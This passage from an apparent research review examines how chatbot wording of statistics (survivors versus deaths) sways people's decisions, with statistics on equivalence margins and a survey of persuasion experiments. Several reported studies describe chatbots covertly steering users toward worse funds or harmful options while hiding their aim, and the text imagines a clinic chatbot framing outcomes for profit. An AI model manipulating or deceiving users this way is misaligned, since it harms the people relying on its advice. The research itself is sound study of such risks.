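| 3 to 11 | Yes | No | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |
| −6 to 12 | No | No | Inconclusive |

The student survey in *Information Access* had an inconclusive result of this kind. When students had opened all four cards, the gap between frames was 6 points, with an interval from −6 to 17.

Treating the questions as fixed can also falsely suggest that an effect is acceptably small. In the five-question example, the interval from 4 to 8 points falls within a 10-point margin, but the interval from −1 to 13 extends beyond it.

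Careless participants cause a similar problem. They shrink the measured effect, which makes a real effect harder to find in an ordinary test and makes it easier to declare the wording harmless in an equivalence test. If the true effect is 12 points but a third of participants skim past the figure, the measured effect will be about 8. The European Medicines Agency therefore asks researchers to plan how they will show that their trial could have detected a real difference. A framing experiment could do this by ending with the disease problem, which usually produces an effect of 25 to 30 points. If the participants show a much smaller effect, a finding of equivalence on the other questions isn't convincing.

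### Where a margin of 10 points comes from

*Information Access* used a margin of 10 points, which the researchers fixed in an analysis plan before most of the data came in. They called the figure a judgement, and a different margin would have changed how many results fell within it. Of 24 combinations of model and card limit, two had their whole interval within 10 points. None would have done so with a margin of 5 points, and six would have with a margin of 15.

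A ten-point margin is also common in medicine, and habit seems to be a large part of the reason. *Non-Inferiority Trials* (Sengul, Escobar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 823 trials that tested whether a new treatment was at most slightly worse than an existing one. Where the margin was an absolute difference, it averaged 11 points in 2014 and 10 in 2019. Only 37% of the 2014 trials and 57% of the 2019 trials gave a reason for their margin. In an earlier review of 168 articles, *Non-inferiority trials: are they inferior?*, just four cited American guidelines that recommend 10% to 12% for particular diseases. One study in *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* justified a 10% margin as typical.

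The right margin depends on the stakes. *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?* cites a review of 67 studies that counted deaths, where the margin averaged 2.8%. The right margin also depends on how common the outcome is. In an example from *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales*, a margin of 15 points would allow a 10% risk to rise to 25%. If 4% of a shop's customers buy the headphones, a 10-point margin would allow the chatbot's wording to more than triple sales.

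When no margin is obvious, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably test. With 100 people in each group, that is d = 0.414, or about 20 percentage points. Lakens points out that such a wide margin at least makes the weakness of the data obvious. The European Medicines Agency wants researchers to justify the margin by its consequences for patients, and considers it bad practice to choose one because a feasible trial can meet it. The agency's rule is better for claims that wording is harmless, because a reader who sees only the word "equivalent" won't notice how weak the data are.

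A margin can be small compared with some other effect and still be too large. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a 5-point margin to test whether eight models were equivalent, because they trailed a more accurate group by 30 to 48 points. That is reasonable for choosing between models, but a small fraction of a large effect can still harm people.

Researchers can also report the smallest margin their data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes the same approach but calls the results exclusion bounds. These bounds show which effects the data rule out, without implying that smaller effects don't matter.

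A margin of 10 points is too wide for chatbot answers. Earlier experiments on people suggest that most effects will be between 0 and 10 points, so almost any of them would count as negligible in a large enough experiment.

### From a framing effect to a shift in choices

Let s be the share of users who choose the operation after the negative frame. After the positive frame, the share is s + t. If a model uses the positive frame at rate p and the negative frame the rest of the time, the share of all its users who choose the operation is

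(1 − p)s + p(s + t) = s + pt.

For two models with frame rates p₁ and p₂, the difference is

(s + p₁t) − (s + p₂t) = (p₁ − p₂)t.

Suppose one model uses the positive frame in 90% of its answers and another uses it in 30%, and the positive frame raises the share of users who choose the operation by 8 percentage points. The difference between the models is then 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 points, so about 48 more of every 1,000 users would choose the operation with the first model.

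Both parts of this calculation are uncertain. If the standard error is 5 points for the difference in frame rates and 2 points for the effect, the standard error of the shift is roughly

√[(0.6 × 2)² + (8 × 0.05)²] = 1.3 points,

which gives a 95% interval from 2.3 to 7.3. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the experiment on people, so a more precise frame rate would hardly help.

The formula assumes that every answer uses exactly one frame. If a model gives answers that use both frames at rate m, and these raise the share choosing the operation by u points compared with the negative frame, the total becomes s + pt + mu. The formula also counts only the effect of wording, so if one model recommends the operation more often than the other, their users' choices may differ by more than 4.8 points.

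It also gives a better way to set the margin for an equivalence test. Suppose the largest acceptable difference between these two models is 2 extra operations per 100 users. Since their frame rates differ by 60 percentage points, the margin for the framing effect should be 2/0.6, or 3.3 percentage points.

### Why multiplying averages can mislead

A model's frame rate and the framing effect can both vary between questions. Suppose users ask about an operation and a loan equally often:

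| Question | Frame rate | Framing effect | Shift compared with always using the negative frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 100% | 12 points | 12.0 points |
| Loan | 20% | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| Average | 60% | 7 points | 6.2 points |

Multiplying the average frame rate by the average effect gives 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 points, which is 2 points too low because the model uses the positive frame most on the question where wording matters most. The missing 2 points are the covariance between the frame rate and the effect.

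If a second model had the opposite habit, with a frame rate of 20% for the operation and 100% for the loan, its shift would be only 2.2 points. Both models would have an average frame rate of 60%, so comparing their averages would not show the 4-point difference in their users' choices.

Researchers should therefore measure frame rates and effects on the same questions, and multiply before averaging:

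overall shift = Σ wᵢ(p₁ᵢ − p₂ᵢ)tᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of users who ask question i. These weights should come from real use. If nine in ten users asked about the operation, the first model's shift compared with always using the negative frame would be 10.8 points instead of 6.2. To get a confidence interval, the researcher can resample whole questions, keeping each question's frame rates and effect together.

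### Comparing two models and calling one biased

Judging whether a single model is biased requires a neutral baseline, though comparing two models does not, because s cancels out. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. The model in the table raises the share choosing the recommended option by 6.2 points compared with always using the negative frame, and by 2.7 points compared with choosing a frame at random. It lowers that share by 0.8 points compared with always using the positive frame.

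Adding a supposedly neutral wording to the experiment may not solve this. The neutral prompts in FrameBench-HPS still gave the probability of the good outcome, so Zhang and colleagues treated comparisons with those prompts as secondary.

### What the estimate leaves out

Some users ignore the answer or read only the recommendation. If everyone in the experiment read the survival figure but a quarter of real users don't, the 4.8-point shift falls to 3.6 points. Follow-up questions will probably reduce it further.

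The experiment measures the effect of one answer, but someone might read the same frame many times while deciding about the operation, and repeated exposure could strengthen or weaken the effect. Small effects also add up over separate decisions. If a model's wording shifts choices by 2 percentage points each time and each user makes ten such decisions, the net change is about one decision for every five users.

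## What experiments with AI-written text have found

The formula for the shift in choices requires a framing effect measured on people who read AI answers. A search up to early December 2026 found no experiment that measured one directly, by giving people two AI-written answers that state the same facts in opposite frames. Many experiments show that AI-written text can change decisions, but in nearly all of them the versions also differ in content, advice or source. The better an experiment held the facts constant, the more its results show about the effect of wording.

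### Summaries that changed a review's sentiment

Alessa and colleagues, who audited AI summaries for changes in sentiment, also tested whether such summaries affect purchases. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, an article from their university, UC San Diego, describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 70 people to read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals.

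The article and the paper's abstract both describe people who read the summaries as "32% more likely" to buy. The difference between 84% and 52% is 32 percentage points, which makes them 62% more likely to buy.

The researchers chose examples with extreme changes in sentiment, such as from negative to positive, so this isn't the effect of a typical summary. Such reversals made up at most 4% of review summaries from the first four models in the audit. If only these reversals changed decisions, each by 32 points, the average effect over all summaries would be about 1 point. Milder changes might add to that or cancel it out.

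The experiment didn't measure the effect of valence framing either, because a summary can turn a negative review into a positive one by leaving out facts, such as a complaint about the battery. To isolate the effect of wording, the experiment would have needed to compare two summaries that kept the same facts.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. With 35 people in each group and one decision per person, the 95% margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. Collecting several decisions from each person would narrow the margin, but by less than collecting the same total number from different people.

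### Balanced and positive-only summaries on a car website

A much larger experiment, reported by Choi, Ghose and colleagues in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, measured real purchases. Between November 2024 and August 2025, they randomly assigned 152,634 users of a car-sales platform in Asia to seven groups. The average car cost about $62,000. One group saw no summary of customer reviews. The other six saw a summary that listed either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths. The summary was labeled "AI-Generated", labeled "Human Editor-Generated" or left unlabeled.

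One balanced summary listed a spacious interior and a comfortable ride as strengths, and high purchase and maintenance costs and a size that made city parking difficult as weaknesses. The positive-only version of such a summary is an example of emphasis framing because it leaves out the weaknesses.

The table counts pairs of a user and a car they looked at, with about 70,000 pairs per group. In the group without a summary, 2.49% of pairs led to an appointment with a dealer and 60 pairs led to a purchase.

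| Label | Appointments, balanced | Appointments, positive-only | Purchases, balanced | Purchases, positive-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51% | 2.70% | 70 | 85 |
| "Human Editor-Generated" | 2.41% | 2.70% | 97 | 110 |
| "AI-Generated" | 2.97% | 2.47% | 38 | 87 |

Without a label, removing the weaknesses raised the appointment rate by about 0.2 percentage points. That looks small partly because so few people make an appointment. The same change in log-odds would raise a 50% rate to about 52%. Purchases rose from 70 to 85, but this could be due to chance.

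Removing a car's weaknesses is a bigger change than rewording them, so this result suggests that valence framing would have modest effects on a shopping site. But the users could also see the reviews' average rating and the price, so a patient who has only a chatbot's answer might respond more strongly.

Balanced summaries with an AI label led to the most appointments of any group and the fewest purchases. Removing the weaknesses from the labeled summaries lowered appointments but raised purchases from 38 to 87, a difference far too large to be chance. Choi, Ghose and colleagues suggest that people trust an AI to have processed a great many reviews, which makes the strengths more attractive at first and the weaknesses more worrying when it's time to pay. The pattern was stronger for cars with more reviews, as we would expect if they are right, but their explanation is still a guess about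 what buyers were thinking.

In an experiment that recorded only appointments, balanced AI-labelled summaries would have appeared to help sales. A framing experiment could mislead in the same way if it records whether users would see a surgeon but not whether they would have the operation.

### Adding a summary to hotel pages

*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com. Adding AI summaries of hotel reviews increased the share of users who booked. It also led users to spend less time on detailed reviews and look at more hotels.

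Wang and colleagues compared having a summary with not having one, so the effect combines everything a summary does, including saving people time. They also found that a summary's sentiment affected how users responded. But a hotel with happier guests should get a more positive summary, so users may have been responding to the hotel's quality rather than the summary's sentiment. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary the sentiment of summaries for the same hotel.

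Reading the opposite frame weakens framing effects. Guests' reviews describe the same facts in many ways, so users who stop reading them have less to counteract the summary's wording.

### News articles in different tones

For *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite real political news in either a neutral or an extreme tone, with either balanced or one-sided content. A different group of 45 Americans read each of the four combinations, and another 45 people read the original. Participants rated how biased and trustworthy the article seemed and how it made them feel.

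According to the paper's abstract, extreme tone increased negative emotions and reduced trust, while one-sidedness had more complicated effects. The introduction gives nearly the opposite summary, that tone made little difference and one-sidedness mattered more. Readers perceived balanced articles with an extreme tone as especially biased. They trusted the text slightly more when told that a language model had modified it.

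These ratings are not decisions, and the facts varied between versions of the articles. One-sided articles leave out one side's arguments, and the models also dropped quotations from some articles without being asked. The earlier audits of summaries recorded changes in sentiment and balance, so the study is more useful for interpreting those audits than for predicting the effect of wording such as "90 were alive".

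### Advice that differs in its recommendation

Experiments on advice can hold the background facts constant while changing what the AI recommends. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* with 400 employees in South Korea who had workplace pensions. In spring 2024, participants divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio, both recommended by AI models using the same product information, and could revise their choice.

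About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation had put 60% of the money into risky products and the other 20%, the risky shares of the final portfolios would differ by about 15 percentage points on average. Of all participants, 81% changed their portfolio, typically moving about halfway towards the recommendation.

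Half of the participants also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. The paragraph had no detectable effect on how far people followed the advice. This is one of the few experiments that separate the recommendation from the words around it, and only the recommendation had a clear effect. But adding an explanation is different from rewording a fact, and with 200 people in each group, a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

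The pension result shows that a change in advice can affect decisions considerably even when the statistics are balanced. This is a problem for chatbot C from the first section, which always gives both figures but changes its advice with the patient's wording.

The largest effects come from chatbots told to promote an option. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund charged more for each purchase, and the other took more of the final balance. For any given amount invested, one fund paid more whatever the index did, but participants had to do some arithmetic to see which.

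Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), an article on an investment website, describes an experiment with 3,700 participants. It says 64% chose the better fund without advice, 87% after talking to a chatbot that promoted it, and 34% after talking to a chatbot that promoted the worse one. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with instructions to steer people subtly and never admit to favouring a fund. When the researchers asked the model neutrally, it picked the better fund in 99% of test runs.

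Telling participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference to its effect. Human advisers on commission had smaller effects than the bank's chatbot. When promoting the worse fund, the chatbot lowered the share of correct choices by 13.6 percentage points more than the human advisers did.

Some of the chatbot's advantage over people may have come from how it argued. Greubel and colleagues found that the chatbot and the human advisers used similar arguments, such as the funds' fees, and gave clear recommendations about equally often. The chatbot's messages were longer and scored higher for persuasiveness, and these scores accounted for a considerable share of its advantage. But GPT-5 mini produced both the advice and the scores, so it may have favoured its own style. Even if the scores are fair, a more persuasive argument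 can differ from a weaker one in much more than valence.

### Hidden aims and open persuasion

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or personal problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was neutral, had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, or had that aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

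In personal decisions, 42.3% of cases moved to a harmful option with the manipulative chatbot, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. For financial decisions, the figures are 61.4% and 28.3% in the results section but 62.3% and 35.8% in the abstract. The figures in the results section are probably correct, because they match the effect size that Sabour and colleagues report. With either set, the chatbot's hidden aim made a difference of around 30 percentage points.

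Adding the list of tactics, which included charm, guilt and urgency, did not make harmful choices more common. The chatbot without the list was free to use the same tactics, so this result doesn't show that technique matters less than the aim. Both chatbots could also make bad arguments, distract people or invent facts. A positive frame does none of these, so the 30-point figure can't be used to estimate its effect.

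Effects in everyday use can be far smaller. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments changed opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

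The gap doesn't show that covert influence is weak each time it occurs, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up, whereas everyone in the third group had to have the persuasive conversation. When a patient asks about an operation, the subject has certainly come up, as it did in the third group. But an answer that merely uses one frame is closer to the covert chatbot, because it doesn't openly argue for anything.

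### Conversations that did not change donations

Maier and colleagues asked people to divide £97 between themselves and a charity, and found no significant effect of AI advice. On average, people gave £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 without advice.

The advice may still have had an effect. For AI advice compared with no advice, the reported test statistic implies a 95% interval from about £10 less donated to £1 more. A fall of £10 would be a third of the average donation. The interval for AI advice compared with human advice is more evenly centred on zero, but it still includes differences of several pounds.

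The chatbot may also have had little influence because it rarely pushed anyone. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged a plan. Its instructions were only to discuss the decision.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. The paper's experiments together covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and length.

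### Does the information or the wording change people's minds?

Other persuasion experiments have found similar results. In *Just the Facts* (2026), AI conversations reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 points when the AI supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without instructions to persuade. The standard persuasive version had about the same effect. Halving the length of the AI's replies didn't detectably weaken the effect. Only the version instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments clearly did worse.

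*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. Models instructed to argue for one side changed people's political views, but the same models had almost no effect when they only informed people. The topics may explain the difference. Facts about a conspiracy theory mostly count against it, so informing people about it is much the same as persuading them. A contested policy has facts on both sides, so there is no reason to expect an even-handed account to move people in one direction.

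If people respond mainly to information, two answers with the same information should differ less in their effects than the versions compared in these experiments. But none of the experiments tested different wordings of the same fact, and they measured beliefs and opinions rather than decisions. In classic framing experiments with human-written text, rewording the same facts changed people's decisions, so wording may still matter when an AI writes the answer.

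In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with AI were 41% more persuasive than a single AI-written message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. The gaps were 2.9 and 3.6 points on a scale of agreement, which implies that the single messages moved opinion by about 7 points. Those messages openly argued for a position, so an informative answer that differs only in its frame would probably move opinion less.

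### The closest test of equivalent facts

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, come closest to testing valence framing by a chatbot. They asked people to imagine that 100 people were stranded in a tunnel after a traffic accident. One plan was described as either "25 people will be saved" or "75 people will die". The other plan had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody, also described in terms of either saving or dying. A chatbot based on GPT-4o mini presented the choice, but the wording came from earlier psychology experiments.

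Before the choice, some participants had a simple conversation in which they answered yes-or-no questions about topics such as their taste in music. Others had a demanding conversation in which they compared musicians whose fees, ratings and numbers of shows depended on those of other musicians, and had to memorise one musician's details.

After the simple conversation, the framing effect was h = 0.205, or about 10 percentage points if opinion is evenly split. After the demanding conversation, it was h = 0.730, or about 36 points. Pilli and Nallur conclude that mental effort makes people more susceptible to framing. If so, a user who asks about an operation at the end of a long and confusing conversation may be more susceptible than one who asks at the start.

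The evidence for that difference is weaker than it first looks. The experiment had 548 participants, but they seem to have been divided among three decision problems, two kinds of conversation and two wordings, which leaves about 46 people per group. The standard error of h is then

√(1/46 + 1/46) = 0.21.

The published 95% intervals extend only about 0.21 either side of each estimate, which is one standard error instead of two. Correct intervals would run from about −10 to 30 percentage points after the simple conversation and from 16 to 54 after the demanding one. The published p-values, 0.39 and 0.001, are consistent with these wider intervals. By the same calculation, the difference between the two conversations is not quite statistically significant (p is about 0.07).

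Like the disease problem, the tunnel problem states only half of the sure outcome, which inflates the effect. So this experiment shows that a familiar framing effect can appear in a chat window, at least after a demanding conversation, but not how much a chatbot's ordinary answers sway people.

The other two framing problems in the study did not compare positive and negative wordings of the same fact. One described the distance to a restaurant in miles or in minutes, and neither unit is more positive. The other told only some participants about the environmental benefits of public transport.

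*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) tested another kind of wording. The share of participants who chose College A rose from 53% to 70% when a chatbot described it as their current employer instead of as one of two new offers. These two descriptions are not equivalent either, because leaving a job can have drawbacks.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* included most of what is needed to test how framing in AI-written text affects people's decisions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 paraphrased the scenarios while keeping the numbers and the frame, but the researchers gave the paraphrases only to other models. The students in the study saw only the researchers' own text.

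### The experiments compared

The table lists the experiments on decisions roughly in order of how well they held the facts constant, and includes the news and political studies for comparison. Effects in percentage points can't be compared directly when the decisions and starting points differ.

| Study | What differed between versions | Same facts? | Stakes | Sample | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
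| Pilli and Nallur | People saved or people dying | Yes, in human-written text with a half-described sure option | Hypothetical | 548, over three problems | About 10 points after a simple conversation, 36 after a demanding one |
| Choi, Kim and colleagues, explanation | Explanation added to the same recommendation | Same portfolio, extra reasons | Bonus for performance | 400 | None detected |
| Choi, Kim and colleagues, recommendation | Aggressive or conservative portfolio | Same product facts, different advice | Bonus for performance | 400 | 37% of the difference carried over |
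| Choi, Ghose and colleagues | Weaknesses included or left out, without a label | No | Real car purchases | 152,634, over seven groups | Appointments 2.51% v 2.70%; purchases 70 v 85 |
| Alessa and colleagues | Original review or summary with a very different sentiment | No | Hypothetical | 70 | 32 points |
| Wang and colleagues | AI summary or none | No | Real hotel bookings | Trip.com users | More bookings |
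| Greubel and colleagues | Chatbot promoting the better or worse fund, or no advice | Same funds, different advice and arguments | Paid experiment | About 3,700, over all groups | Better fund chosen 23.6 points more or 29.3 points less often |
| Maier and colleagues | AI advice, human advice or none | No | Real money, through a lottery | 572 | £4.60 less with AI than without advice, not significant |
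| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI or human persuader | No | Real donations | 6,923, over all experiments | AI nearly three times as effective |
| Sabour and colleagues | Neutral chatbot or one with a hidden aim | No | Hypothetical | 233 | About 30 points more harmful choices |
| Khatiwada and colleagues | Tone and balance of a news article | No | Ratings only | 225 | Less trust with extreme tone, according to the abstract |
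| Velez and colleagues | Covert persuasion, open persuasion or neither | No | Political opinions | 3,160 | 1 point covert, 21 points open |

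## Whether neutral framing is a coherent target

If wording can sway users, an obvious demand is that chatbots should frame things neutrally. But "neutral framing" can mean at least four things:

- The wording has no valence, so it names neither the good outcome nor the bad one.
- The answer states both figures.
- The wording leads people to the choice they would make on a better standard, such as full reflection.
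- The framing is even-handed, meaning that the frame doesn't depend on which option the model favours.

An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose 70% of users accept an operation after reading that 90 of 100 patients were alive at one year, 55% accept after reading that 10 were dead, and 60% accept after reading both figures. Suppose 68% would accept if they had every relevant fact, a surgeon to question and a week to think. The table compares five chatbots, counting only the effect of their wording.

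| Chatbot | Users who accept | States both figures? | Distance from the reflective 68% | Even-handed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always counts survivors | 70% | No | 2 points | Yes |
| Always counts deaths | 55% | No | 13 points | Yes |
| Picks a frame by tossing a coin | 62.5% | No | 5.5 points | Yes |
| Always gives both figures | 60% | Yes | 8 points | Yes |
| Counts survivors when it recommends the operation and deaths when it advises against it | 62.5%, if it recommends the operation half the time | No | 5.5 points | No |

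The chatbot that never mentions deaths comes closest to the reflective choice. The last chatbot always words the facts to support its own advice, yet its wording produces the same overall share as a coin toss.

The midpoint of 62.5% depends on which two sentences the researcher tested. If the negative sentence had been "10 were not alive" and 62% had accepted after reading it, the midpoint would be 66%, although the facts would be the same. The midpoint is therefore not a neutral baseline, and it can't be used to show that giving both figures discourages 2.5% of users.

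### Wording without valence

A sentence about how often something happens has to name what happens, so "90 were alive" names survival and "10 were dead" names death. If a sentence names neither, as in "the results split 90 to 10", the reader has to guess which number counts the living. Technical terms have the same problem, because "survival rate" and "mortality rate" each name one outcome. Even the prompts that Zhang and colleagues wrote as neutral name the good outcome, by giving "the estimated probability of a positive outcome".

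Some wordings have less valence than others. Going by DeKay's results on negation, "10 were not alive" may put fewer people off than "10 were dead". But it still gives the number of deaths, and it is odd enough that a reader might wonder why the writer avoided the word "dead".

Whether wording is positive or negative can also depend on the reader. "Of every 100 couples, 30 conceived within the year" is good news for a couple who want a child and bad news for a couple who don't. Without information about what the user wants, a chatbot can't determine which frame it is using.

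A more modest aim is to use the customary wording, which gives readers less reason to look for a hidden message. But customs differ between fields. Cancer specialists often quote five-year survival, while surgeons often quote deaths within 30 days. A patient choosing between drugs and surgery could then see a survival rate for one treatment and a death rate for the other. In DeKay's experiment, such mismatches produced the largest effects.

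### Both figures

Giving both figures avoids choosing a side, but one still has to come first. "90 were alive and 10 were dead" ends on the deaths, while the reverse order ends on the survivors. Zhang and colleagues always put the good outcome first in prompts that gave both probabilities. A chatbot could pick the order at random, which would balance the two orders across users, but each user would still read only one.

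The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of outcomes. If the chatbot gives separate figures for patients who recovered fully, lived with complications or died, it can list them in six orders. The words that join the figures also matter, since the "but" in "90 were alive, but 10 were dead" seems to stress the deaths.

A chatbot can also state both figures in more than one way, and DeKay found that the choice still affects decisions. It could pair "alive" with "not alive", "dead" with "not dead", or "alive" with "dead". The last pair seems the fairest because it describes each group by what happened to it, but that is a judgement about language and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

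Despite these problems, this is the easiest of the four meanings to put into practice, because a developer can ask for it in one sentence and a reader can see at once whether an answer complies. Experiments would still need to test whether it makes people less susceptible to framing.

### The choice a person would make on reflection

Someone who cares about results might say that the neutral wording is whichever one leads people to the choice they would make after full reflection. In the invented example, that would be the wording that counts only survivors, because 70% is closest to 68%.

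But a wording can match the overall share without matching individuals' choices. Suppose that of 100 users who read about survivors, 60 accept and would also accept on reflection, 10 accept but would refuse on reflection, and 8 refuse but would accept on reflection. Reflection would change 18 of these users' choices. Suppose also that of 100 users who read both figures, 58 accept and would also accept on reflection, 2 accept but would refuse on reflection, and 10 refuse but would accept on reflection. Reflection would change only 12 choices in this group, even though its 60% acceptance rate is further than the first group's 70% from the 68% who would accept on reflection.

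The larger difficulty is finding out what people would choose on reflection. LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment suggests that asking them to think harder may not be enough. Asking patients a year later whether they are glad they had the operation would leave out the ten who died. Most FrameBench-HPS scenarios don't specify what the user values or which answer an expert would give, so Zhang and colleagues can't say which of two conflicting recommendations was right. They also warn that consistent advice can still be bad.

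Researchers could at least check whether people make the same choices after reflection, whichever frame they saw first. They would give half the participants survival figures and half death figures, then give everyone both figures, time to think and a conversation with a surgeon. If 68% of each group accepted surgery in the end, it would make sense to speak of a reflective choice, at least for the group as a whole. If 72% of one group and 62% of the other accepted, the first frame would still be affecting choices after reflection, and there would be two reflective standards with no neutral way to choose between them.

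Such a check would need about 1,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the two groups differ by less than 5 points, assuming they don't differ at all. Testing a single question would therefore take more than 3,600 conversations with a surgeon.

The check could also fail because some patients may have no settled preference about the operation for reflection to uncover. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that economists who correct for people's mistakes tend to assume that each person has a perfectly rational chooser hidden inside. They see no psychological basis for this assumption. If they are right, some patients form their preference partly in response to how the doctor describes the operation.

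### Even-handedness

A chatbot is even-handed if it is equally likely to use the positive frame whether or not it favours the operation, with the survival figures held constant:

P(positive frame | model recommends the operation) = P(positive frame | model advises against it).

Researchers can measure neutrality in this sense from the chatbot's answers, without recruiting users. This sense also addresses the most worrying use of framing, in which a model reports survivors for the option it steers the user toward and deaths for the alternative.

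But an even-handed chatbot can still tilt every answer the same way. Chatbot A from the first section, which always reports the number of survivors, is even-handed, and so is a chatbot that always reports the number of deaths. In the invented example, 15 more of every 100 users would accept the operation if they used Chatbot A instead of the other one.

Using the same frame for every option doesn't remove the framing effect either. McNeil's lung cancer statistics always used the same frame for surgery and radiation, yet more people chose radiation when the statistics were given as deaths rather than survival. Deaths from surgery come earlier than deaths after radiation, so the choice of frame affected one treatment more than the other.

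Chatbot B, which repeats the user's wording, may also pass, because its frame is unrelated to what it recommends. Anyone who objects to the copying needs to add a requirement that the frame not depend on the user's wording.

A constant tilt may also be deliberate. A clinic that earns money from operations could instruct its chatbot to always describe outcomes by how many patients survive, never by how many die. The chatbot would use the same framing whatever it advised, so it would pass a test of even-handedness while serving the clinic's interests.

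### Whether some framing is unavoidable

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that people who present choices can't avoid influencing them. In *Nudge* (2008), they describe a school cafeteria where children tend to take the food that comes first, and the director has to put it in some order. A random order would lead children in some schools to eat less healthily than in others for no good reason. The director also can't rely on what the children would choose on their own if that choice depends on the order. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that the director should choose the order that makes the children better off, all things considered, while leaving every dish available.

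*Nudge* applies the same reasoning to a doctor who can say that 90 of 100 patients are alive after five years or that 10 are dead. A chatbot is in the same position. Choosing the frame by coin toss is like arranging the food at random. Picking the frame that best matches the choices people make on reflection is close to what Thaler and Sunstein recommend, since they want nudges to leave people better off in their own judgment.

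Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that some nudges are justified, but they object to treating all influence alike. A doctor who happens to mention survivors affects the patient's choice by accident, while one who mentions them because patients are then more likely to agree is using a weakness in their reasoning to control the decision. On this view, choosing words in order to influence a patient isn't justified just because some influence is unavoidable.

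A cafeteria can put only one dish first, but a chatbot's answer can include both the survival and the death figures. The argument that framing is unavoidable holds for a single sentence and for the order of the two figures, but it doesn't show that a chatbot has to give only one of them.

The number of people affected also matters. Surgeons differ in how they talk, so the effects of their wording partly cancel out across a country, whereas one model may use the same wording with millions of patients. A consistent bias toward positive or negative wording that would be harmless in one surgeon could then change many decisions in the same direction.

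### Whether it can be reasonable to respond to a frame

Sher and McKenzie's argument about information leakage implies that some people who respond to a frame are reasoning well. Those who demand neutrality assume that such people are making a mistake.

If so, the best wording could be the one from which readers draw true conclusions, even if it affects their decisions. Chatbot A does badly by that standard, because readers may take "90 were alive" as a hint that the operation is safer than most. Because Chatbot A is even-handed, its choice of wording carries no such information, but it doesn't tell readers this.

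The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends framing effects on different grounds. In *Rational framing effects* (2022), he argues that it can be rational to prefer an act under one description and not under another, even when one knows they describe the same act. His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek king whose fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following the will of Artemis to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following the will of Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act.

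Bermúdez thinks this pattern can be rational because each description brings out a real reason. Agamemnon has duties as a king and as a father, and neither description captures both. Looking at the same act through several frames can be part of thinking carefully about a hard decision.

A defender of description invariance can reply that these are reasons to weigh before deciding. Once Agamemnon sees that the two descriptions fit the same act, he can combine them and ask whether to kill his daughter to obey a goddess and save his expedition. If his preference still depends on which description he heard last, he hasn't finished deciding. Bermúdez would answer that there may be no frame-free position from which to weigh a king's duties against a father's, so a fuller description won't settle the matter.

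Agamemnon's case is a poor guide to survival figures, whoever is right about it. "Following Artemis's will" and "murdering his daughter" draw attention to different considerations, so the case is closer to emphasis framing than to valence framing. The same is true when a patient thinks of the operation first as a chance to walk without pain and then as a risk of leaving young children without a parent. By contrast, "90 were alive" and "10 were dead" draw attention to the same consideration. One sentence may bring the children to mind more vividly, but the patient could have thought of them after reading either.

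Bermúdez's argument also applies to people who hold several frames in mind at once, but users in most framing experiments see only one. The argument therefore supports having a chatbot offer more frames, but it gives no reason to think that a user who has read only one has decided well.

### Framing and informed consent

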